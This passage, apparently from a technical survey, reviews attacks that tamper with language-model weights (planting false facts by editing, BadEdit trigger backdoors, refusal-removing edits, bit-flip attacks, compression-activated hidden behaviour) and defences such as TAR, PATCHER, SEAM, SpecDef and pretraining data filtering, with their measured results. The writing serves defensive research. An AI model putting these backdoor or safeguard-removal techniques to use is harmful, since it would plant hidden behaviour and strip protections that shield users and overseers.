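*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested later methods on much longer series of edits. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, produced the intended answers only 0.14% of the time. The unedited model scored 36.8% on the same questions. Two newer methods, UltraEdit and StableEdit, which the paper introduces, scored about 90%. On another dataset, they scored 69.0% and 72.4% after 500,000 edits, compared with 24.9% for the unedited model.

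The newer methods rescale the gradients behind each edit, using a running mean m and standard deviation s from all the edits so far:

z′ = (z − m) / s

Subtracting the mean removes the part that all edits share, which would otherwise push the weights in the same direction every time. If 20,000 edits each move the weights by one unit, the total movement is 20,000 units when the edits all point the same way, but only about 141 (√20,000) when they are at right angles to one another. Ma and colleagues found that updates were nearly at right angles in the methods that use rescaling. When they removed this step from StableEdit, a Mistral model scored no better than it had before editing.

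### Planting false facts

Meng and colleagues warned that someone could add misinformation to a model by editing its weights. It is harder to tell whether the edited model uses the false fact consistently than whether it repeats it.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the usual tests of model editing can overstate success. Many studies give the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer when checking each later one. UltraEdit succeeded on 89.9% of edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by that measure, but on 58.5% when the model had to write the whole answer itself. The high scores in long editing runs may be inflated in the same way.

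The researchers then gave the edited models multiple-choice questions that offered both the newly planted answer and the model's original one. They did three rounds of editing on the same 1,000 questions, first with correct answers, then with false ones, then with the correct ones again. The table shows how often the model chose the most recently planted answer.

| Editing method | Correct answers | False answers | Correct answers again |
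|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The unedited model chose the correct answer 33.7% of the time, so two of the three methods had changed its choices very little even in the first round. AlphaEdit planted false answers more successfully, but the model chose them less often when the prompt included other text. A passage supporting the model's original answer reduced the rate to 7.5%, and irrelevant text reduced it to 28.0%. AlphaEdit also damaged general ability more as edits accumulated.

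The false answers went into models that already had 1,000 edits, so inserting them into a fresh model might be easier. No method got back to its first-round score in the third round, which suggests that undoing false edits with more edits is unreliable. A developer who finds planted facts would do better to restore a clean copy of the weights.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar weakness in edits made with questions and answers. When they rephrased the question as an unfinished sentence, the model failed to give the edited answer about 70% of the time. This inconsistency limits what an attacker can change, but it may not prevent harm. A user who asks the question the attacker prepared for would still get the false answer and would have little reason to rephrase it.

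### Editing attacks on newer models

An attacker can also create a backdoor by storing a trigger as the key and a malicious response as the value. BadEdit, an attack built on MEMIT, uses several such pairs because the trigger has to work in many different sentences. The BadEdit paper reports high success rates on models from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B.

Li and colleagues retested BadEdit in the unified evaluation published with their May 2026 survey. For comparability, they used the same three base models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, to test representative attacks and defences applied before, during and after fine-tuning. They also included two instruction-trained models in some experiments and paired attacks from one stage with defences from another.

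BadEdit was tested on models classifying the sentiment of short texts and the topics of news stories. The attack succeeded if the trigger changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen label. The table shows accuracy on texts without the trigger, where guessing would score 50% on sentiment and 25% on news.

| Edited model | Attack success, sentiment | Accuracy, sentiment | Attack success, news | Accuracy, news |
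|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.7% | 61.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.7% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 81.9% | 0% | 51.5% |

These rates are far below the near-perfect results reported for GPT-2. But several of the models could barely do the task, and the attack score counts only texts the model had classified correctly. The news accuracies in the study all match fractions of 167, which suggests that the test set had 167 stories. If so, the 40.0% success rate was calculated from at most 54 stories.

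Li and colleagues suggest that newer models have more layers, which dilute an edit to one or two of them. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has only 16. BadEdit may need more adjustment for newer models. Its poor transfer doesn't show that newer models resist editing in general, since Ma and colleagues' methods made thousands of successful edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

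Backdoors planted by fine-tuning worked better in the same evaluation. One such attack got all five models to answer harmful requests 56% to 96% of the time when the trigger was present. Further safety training cut the rate from 56% to 6% in the instruction-trained Qwen model but raised it from 82% to 88% in the instruction-trained Llama model. Defences designed for fine-tuning attacks also had unpredictable effects on BadEdit. One reduced a 40.0% success rate to zero, while another nearly doubled a 20.7% rate.

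### Models with their refusals removed

Refusals are an easier target than a backdoor because they depend largely on one direction in a model's activations, and someone with the weights can calculate an edit that suppresses it. Stokel-Walker reports that one modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its maker. He also reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

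Such models are now common. The count of more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on the models' labels. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) instead used a language model to classify repositories on the site and found 3,471 original models with weakened safeguards, published between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. The earlier *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. These counts used different search methods and covered different periods, so they can't show a trend. They include models modified by fine-tuning as well as by editing.

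In the 10a Labs data, which uses one consistent count, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software that automates the edits appeared in late 2025. That software accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which suggests editing has overtaken fine-tuning as the usual way to remove refusals.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, mostly from other people's models, and copies also circulate on other sites. A model can therefore remain available after its original upload is removed. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

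### Bit flips in memory

A running model keeps its weights in memory as bits, and flipping a single bit can change a weight enormously. In a common 8-bit format that covers −128 to 127, the number 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123.

Attackers can cause such bit flips without permission to write to the model's memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that it disturbs the charge in nearby ones. The attacker has to run code on the same physical machine as the model and usually needs to know the weights to choose which bits to flip.

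Researchers first studied this attack on image classifiers. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 of a classifier's 93 million bits, reducing its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Random noise and worst-case changes to an image differ in a similar way in their effects on a classifier.

With language models, an attacker may want the model to keep working but stop refusing harmful requests. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) achieved this in models with billions of weights by flipping fewer than 25 bits, and in some cases only five. It demonstrated the attack with Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) later produced bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor and used them to damage image classifiers.

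Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need bit flips, since they can edit the file directly. The most likely target is an open-weight model that a company runs on shared hardware, because the attacker can study the public weights but can't otherwise change the running copy. The flips don't alter the stored file, so checking it would not reveal them, but reloading the model from it would remove them.

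### Behaviour that appears after compression

Compression also changes weights without training, and a supplier can prepare a model so that compressing it activates hidden behaviour. As a toy example, suppose a model misbehaves when two of its weights add up to 2 or more. At full precision each weight is 0.6, so they total 1.2 and the model behaves normally. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the compressed model misbehaves. The supplier has chosen weights whose rounding errors add up, whereas rounding errors usually go in different directions and partly cancel.

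The supplier needs control of the published weights and typically trains them in advance. The user then has to compress the model in a way the supplier anticipated. *Mind the Gap* measured the effect in three language models that people commonly compress to run on personal computers. Depending on the supplier's goal, the compressed copies wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision originals, inserted chosen content up to 85.0 points more often, or refused harmless requests up to 30.1 points more often.

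Li and colleagues also describe an attack in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the hidden behaviour. The supplier doesn't need to know what data the user will choose, though the attack weakens if the user's task conflicts with that behaviour. Its designers tested it only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

### Edits compared with fine-tuning

Time and money are rarely the deciding factors. Ma and colleagues found that six editing methods took between 0.07 and 6.02 seconds per fact on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so 20,000 edits would take from 23 minutes to about 33 hours. Some methods need expensive hardware. Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit uses about 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model of that size. Fine-tuning can be just as cheap, as Qi and colleagues showed with an attack that cost 20 cents.

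Editing and fine-tuning differ more in the access they require. To edit a model, an attacker must be able to read and change its weights directly, which most fine-tuning services don't let customers do. Editing is more precise than simple fine-tuning for changing one isolated fact. But the backdoor results suggest that training would probably work better for teaching a model a new behavior across many situations.

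A small edit can also leave a recognisable pattern. In the Space Needle example, subtracting the original matrix from the better of the two edited ones leaves the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which are multiples of each other. In a real matrix with thousands of rows, full fine-tuning would almost never produce a difference whose rows are all multiples of a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this rank-one pattern can be used to find which layer someone edited with ROME, and how the edited weights can be used to infer what kind of fact changed, such as a location.

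A merged rank-1 adapter would leave the same pattern, so the pattern does not prove that someone made a ROME edit. It also does not identify who made the change, and Casper and colleagues list tracing the origins of modified models among the field's open problems. Compression makes tracing harder still, because rounding alters nearly every weight and can obscure the traces of a small edit.

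## Adversarial training against changes to weights

Nobody can stop a person from retraining or editing weights they have downloaded, but the developer may be able to train the model beforehand so that such changes do less damage. Most attempts borrow from adversarial training for image classifiers, which trains a network on the worst alterations an attack can find. The version for weights adds the alteration δ to θ instead of to the image:

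min over θ: [ max over δ in S: average over (x, y) of L(x, y; θ + δ) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and S is the set of weight changes the model should withstand. The maximum is now outside the average because a single weight change δ applies to every request, whereas an attacker can alter each photograph differently.

### Flat regions of the loss

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two methods from 2020 that already perturbed weights in this way, adversarial weight perturbation and sharpness-aware minimisation. Their designers wanted to improve models' performance on new data, not their resistance to tampering.

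Sharpness-aware minimisation allows any δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most ρ. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, and the worst change then points along the gradient:

δ = ρ × ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The training program perturbs the weights by δ, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The perturbation resembles the one in the fast gradient sign method, but it changes weights instead of pixels.

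Adversarial training against weight changes favours flat regions of the loss surface. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance ρ raises the loss by about ½cρ², where c is the curvature. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case increase is 0.5 if c is 100 and 0.005 if c is 1. A flat refusal loss should widen the safety basin, the region where random weight changes leave refusals intact. But fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random, and it can move them further than ρ.

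### Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine (2024) was an early attempt to use the min-max idea against harmful fine-tuning, and it perturbs activations instead of weights. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) explain in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that harmful fine-tuning shifts the internal states a model uses to represent harmful requests. Vaccine simulates the worst such shift in each layer and trains the model to refuse anyway.

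Booster simulates the attacker more directly, by taking one step of harmful fine-tuning. A later defence, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), uses the same kind of step. Let g be the gradient on a batch of harmful examples. The simulated attack moves the weights to

θ̃ = θ − ε × g / ‖g‖

and the training program measures the harmful gradient again at that point, giving g̃. It then updates the original weights using

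g(safe) + λ(g − g̃)

where g(safe) is the ordinary gradient from safety training and λ sets the strength of the defence. The second term reduces the amount by which one harmful step can lower the harmful loss.

As a toy example, suppose the harmful loss is ½cx² and the model starts at x = 1. A step of 0.1 towards the minimum lowers the loss by 0.095c. The defence can shrink this reduction by lowering c, which flattens the harmful loss so that the attacker's first step achieves little. But the defence doesn't directly control what happens on the hundredth step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* reports that Booster's designers found only marginal gains against stronger perturbations.

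### TAR's inner and outer loops

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated a longer attack in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training, and runs two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a simulated attacker copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy, then uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. Each outer step draws from several kinds of simulated attack. The full goal is

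min over θ: λ₁ × average over attacks of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ measures how badly the safeguard fails after the attack. L₂ protects ordinary abilities by keeping the model's predictions accurate on harmless text and its internal states close to their starting values.

An exact gradient must account for how a change in θ alters all 64 attack steps. TAR skips this calculation by treating the attack's total displacement as a constant. Suppose each attack step moves one weight 1% of the remaining distance to the attacker's target. Raising that weight by 1 before the attack then raises it by only 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, afterwards. Under the shortcut, the increase would still be 1. With billions of weights, the error varies by direction, so the shortcut can make the update's direction partly wrong as well as its size.

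The choice of L₁ made a large difference. An earlier method had tried to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later on. For removing dangerous knowledge, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p log p

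Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. Training to maximise entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacker at all 64 steps. For refusals, the training used the loss from direct preference optimisation.

In the version published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to test expert knowledge related to weapons. Guessing scores 25%. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject.

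| Restricted subject | No defence | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR therefore prevented these attacks from recovering most of the restricted knowledge, but scores in other subjects fell by 7 to 13 points. In one test on biology, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, although the defender had simulated only 64. A loss of 7 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.1%.

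The results for refusals were much weaker. After five attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 version of their paper that TAR did not withstand attacks that trained an adapter instead of the full model.

### PATCHER

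Simulating long attacks is expensive. If TAR runs one new attack at each of its 750 outer steps, it needs 750 × 64 = 48,000 attack steps. PATCHER, the method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*, runs longer attacks but reuses each one many times. It has three stages:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 300 steps, which gives θ(attacked).
2. Subtract to get the attack vector, δ = θ(attacked) − θ.
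3. Hold δ fixed and train θ on refusals for 1,000 steps, using the loss below. Then return to the first stage.

αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

L is the cross-entropy loss on refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse with the attack vector added, and the second trains it to refuse without it. The researchers set α to 0.5 because a value of 1 could make the model incoherent.

They repeated the cycle 15 times, for a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training. A version that ran the attack and the defence at the same time cut this to 1.55 hours but used more than twice as much memory as ordinary training.

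As θ changes, a reused δ becomes a poorer approximation of what a new attack would do. When the researchers refreshed δ every 200 steps instead of every 1,000, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% instead of 18.2%. Their main results use the 1,000-step interval, which takes less compute.

The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. Suppose the real attack takes T steps and the simulated one takes t, with t no larger than T. The relative error in the defender's gradient is then at most about

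η × [ M₁T + M₂G(T − t) ]

where η is the learning rate, M₁ and M₂ limit the curvature of the harmful and refusal losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. A larger t makes the second term smaller.

The formula probably explains little of the measured improvement. For the 2,000-step test attack, raising t from 50 to 300 lowers the limit by only 6% if M₁ equals M₂G, yet that change made the defence much stronger in the experiments. The formula also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the simulated one.

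Work on image generators also supports using long simulations. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports that a longer simulated attack matched the direction of a real attack's later updates better than a short one did. Its method also reuses the simulated attack, computing a new displacement once per pass through the training data.

### PATCHER's uneven results

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The researchers defended it in five ways, fine-tuned each version on three attack datasets, and measured the attack success rate on AdvBench.

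| Source of the attack data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second collection | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third collection | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut the rate by about two thirds when the attacker's data came from the collection it had trained against, but by only 6% when the data came from the third collection. A real attacker chooses the data, so the third row is at least as relevant as the first.

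Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every row. Vaccine may have done worse partly because its designers focused mainly on adapter attacks, while the attacks tested here changed all the weights.

On two larger models, PATCHER lowered the share of harmful requests answered after the first kind of attack from 56.2% to 33.1% (Qwen3-4B) and from 90.7% to 56.4% (Llama-3-8B). All three tested models started as base models with some instruction training, so the tests don't show how much PATCHER would add to a model that its developer had already trained extensively to refuse.

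PATCHER did less well in many of the researchers' other tests than in the main one. Averaged over three sets of requests, its advantage over ordinary safety training was 30 percentage points in the main test. In 11 variations that changed the attacker's training settings or the harmless part of the data, the advantage was between 3 and 16 points. In two of four tests with a different attack objective, PATCHER did slightly worse than ordinary training.

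The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. The main results count the replies that Qwen3-Max gave the highest harmfulness score. Four other language models graded the replies from the first attack too:

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |

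PATCHER ranked first under every judge, but its advantage was 3 to 6 points under the other four. One student checked 650 replies by hand and agreed with 78% of the "harmful" labels from Qwen3-Max, the main judge. This gives some support to its labels, but the researchers report no such check for the other judges. PATCHER probably helps against this attack, but how much is uncertain.

Although PATCHER trains models against changes to their weights, it also made them harder to jailbreak with prompts alone. On AdvBench, the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods fell from 53.5% to 15.0%, from 12.0% to 1.5%, and from 95.5% to 53.5%.

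Defences of this kind can also hinder harmless learning. After adapter training on data that included school mathematics problems, models defended by Booster solved at most 8.0% of the test problems, compared with up to 16.0% for models given ordinary safety training. Models defended by PATCHER did better, solving 16.6% to 23.0%.

### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues instead proposed letting the attack proceed but making it ruin the model. They defined the problem of task blocking, which is to keep a model easy to adapt to permitted tasks but make it hard to adapt to a forbidden one. Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring, simulated fine-tuning on the forbidden task and trained the starting weights to make that fine-tuning fail. They tested it in a scenario where an attacker wanted to use a language model to extract demographic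 information about people.

Wang and colleagues argue that such a model remains vulnerable to intensive attacks, because nothing ties its harmful learning to its ordinary abilities. Their method, SEAM, adds that link. Let gₐ be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine of the angle between them as negative as possible. One harmful step with learning rate η then changes the harmless loss by about

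−η × ‖gₐ‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cosine

Suppose the gradients have lengths of 2 and 3 and the learning rate is 0.01. If the cosine between them is 0.3, the harmful step lowers the harmless loss by 0.018, so the attacker's model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. The same step raises the harmless loss by 0.048 if the cosine is −0.8, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as the attacker keeps training.

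SEAM has two further terms. One raises the harmful loss at the start, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The other trains the model to refuse. Calculating how the cosine depends on the weights would normally require a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead estimate this dependence by comparing gradients at nearby points.

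SEAM's models reportedly kept low harmfulness scores after mild attacks and became useless after strong ones. However, the argument for the trap covers only the next step from the current weights, and the two gradients may no longer oppose each other after the weights have moved.

TamperBench tested a related defence, SDD, which aims to make the model's answers worse as harmful training proceeds. TamperBench's limit on lost ability makes it a demanding test for this approach. Hossain and colleagues found that two 8-billion-weight models defended with SDD had average harmfulness scores after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended scores. The search for attacks had evidently found ways to make those models harmful without causing their abilities to collapse. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM.

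### Slowing harmful learning

Many of these methods can be understood as attempts to make harmful training take longer. Suppose the attacker's loss is ½cx², and the attacker starts at x = 1 and wants to reach 0. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − ηc) × old x

With a curvature c of 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and the attacker covers 90% of the total in 22 steps. If the defender cuts the curvature tenfold, each step covers only a hundredth of the remaining distance, and the same progress takes 230 steps. But the attacker can raise the learning rate to 1, which brings ηc back to 0.1 and the number of steps back to 22.

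Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and conclude that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work. They propose increasing the curvature instead. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when the learning rate η exceeds 2/c, where c is the curvature in the steepest direction, so one very steep direction limits the learning rate for all the others. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 10,000, the learning rate must stay below 0.0002. In a direction with a curvature of 1, covering 90% of the distance to the minimum then takes at least 11,500 steps.

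SpecDef multiplies the largest components of a few weight matrices by a very large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. The model gives almost exactly the same answers as before, but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it. Changing a model with 20 billion weights this way takes less than 15 seconds. With a large enough factor, fine-tuning failed at every learning rate tested.

SpecDef has two serious limitations. It slows all fine-tuning, including the harmless fine-tuning that many people download open models to do. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that control the speed of learning, and they conclude that security against determined attackers will require a different approach. Slowing fine-tuning might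 still reduce accidents.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a method that blocks harmful gradients instead of slowing them. In its designers' strictest setting, harmful fine-tuning did not raise the attack success rate in any of six tests. The method works during training, so it probably suits a provider's own fine-tuning service better than a downloaded model, where the user chooses the training software.

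### Independent tests

Defences against fine-tuning have often looked much stronger in their designers' tests than in independent ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise. Its designers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

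Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the same defended model, code and attack settings as the original evaluation, but they shuffled the attack data randomly and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high on harmfulness as an attack on the undefended model. An attacker could get this result by running the attack several times and keeping the most harmful model. The original result was within the range they observed, so it was reproducible but unrepresentative.

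TAR also failed in some runs of its designers' own attacks when only the random seed changed. Qi and colleagues found that other small changes could alter the results for these defences, including a different implementation of the same training method and a different prompt format in the final test. They tested only the version of TAR that restricts dangerous knowledge, because its designers had made only modest claims about the refusal version.

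The 2024 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, and the 2025 version claims hundreds. Rosati and colleagues measured how long several defended models took to relearn enough biology to score 60% on WMDP. At the lowest of five learning rates, TAR's model still scored about 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% after 66 to 126 steps on average. A model whose biology knowledge had been removed without such protection took 20 to 33 steps. TAR therefore made the attack take roughly three times as many steps in most cases, a real but small obstacle. None of the ten earlier defences they tested held up across all the learning rates, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to design.

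Hossain and colleagues tested TAR on refusals. It lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45% to about 18%, even before any attack. Of the 27 percentage points lost, 8 came from failures to follow the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore reflect poorer answers rather than surviving refusals.

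They also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-weight models, using each method's recommended settings. With Booster and three others, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The other two defences, including a version of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

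These results resemble those of Athalye and colleagues, whose new attacks broke most of the image defences they examined. Weight defences are even harder to test, because an attacker with the weights can vary the data, the length of training and much else. Qi and colleagues suggest stating exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not cover longer attacks or better tools.

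Measuring safety only at the end of an attack can also hide useful differences between defences. A defence that fails after 20 steps looks the same as one that fails after 400 if the tester checks only after 1,000. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout the attack and combines them into one score. It too found failures in existing defences.

Safeguards that resist fine-tuning do not necessarily resist other tampering, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found when it tested them against methods that involve no training.

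The most encouraging results come from weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an adapter attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR. Tuned Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. The tuned version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

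A fine-tuning service can limit how long users train and remove most of the harmful examples it recognises, so the weakened attack reasonably approximates the attacks that might remain. Tuned defences could be worth using on such a service, especially against accidents. With a downloaded model, the attacker decides how long to train and on what, and no tested defence withstood the full-strength attacks.

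## Data filtering, access limits and checks on modified models

No tested training method protects downloaded weights against a determined attacker. Developers therefore also rely on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, restricting who may fine-tune it and how, or checking modified models before people use them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what its weights already contain. If a model never learned how to culture a pathogen, an attacker has to teach it, which should take much more data than reviving something it has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and others on data without text on topics related to biological weapons.

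The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier separates hazardous text from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

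The two main filtered models relied mostly on the blocklist. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the researchers used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, or 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they did the same for one model and used the classifier for the other, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, and Casper and colleagues note that the filter discarded many harmless documents.

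To measure what the models knew, the researchers used the biology questions in WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that TAR's designers also used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

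Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of reading, common sense and knowledge outside biology, but the models were weak. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions, so the effect of filtering on a leading model's general abilities remains uncertain.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal states for harmful text. Earlier safeguards, including TAR, had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

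The longest attack the researchers tried was 10,000 steps, so resistance to longer attacks is unknown. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two GPUs. The result is therefore good evidence of resistance to an attacker with a small budget, but weaker evidence of resistance to one with millions of dollars, like the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

### Where filtering falls short

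A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did not, even though the summary contained the answer, so combining the two methods gave broader protection. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

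This gap matters less if the user had to find the information first, since anyone who can search for a paper can also read it. But a model can still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others. The researchers suggest that the gap could be useful in a hosted model, because a provider could give trusted biologists access to a restricted library without training the model on it.

Teaching the model falsehoods did not strengthen the filter. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect content, then added the rewritten documents to the last phase of training. The extra data often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

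Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data. It has been less effective at preventing general tendencies, such as toxic language, or removing knowledge of narrow topics within a field. OpenAI's weaker filter for gpt-oss had little visible effect.

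Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its coding skills will be an important test. Larger models may also need stricter filters if they can learn a subject from fewer examples. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after an expensive training run.

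Data filtering does not help preserve a model's refusals. A filtered model that has lost them will still write threats or fraudulent emails, because these require no specialist knowledge.

### Protections during fine-tuning

The provider of a fine-tuning service runs the training itself, so it has options that the developer of a downloaded model lacks, starting with screening the customer's data. On Microsoft's service, a job fails if the screening finds harmful content above a set severity, and the customer gets a message naming the type of harm. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that screening examples one at a time can fail, because data can make a model harmful even if every example looks harmless.

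A provider can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. This kept Llama-2-7B-chat inside its safety basin in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Other methods change how much the model learns from each example. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the model's existing safety training to decide. For a request xᵢ with training reply yᵢ, they compute

rᵢ = log( P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P(refusal | xᵢ) )

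and give the example a share of the update equal to

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ / τ)

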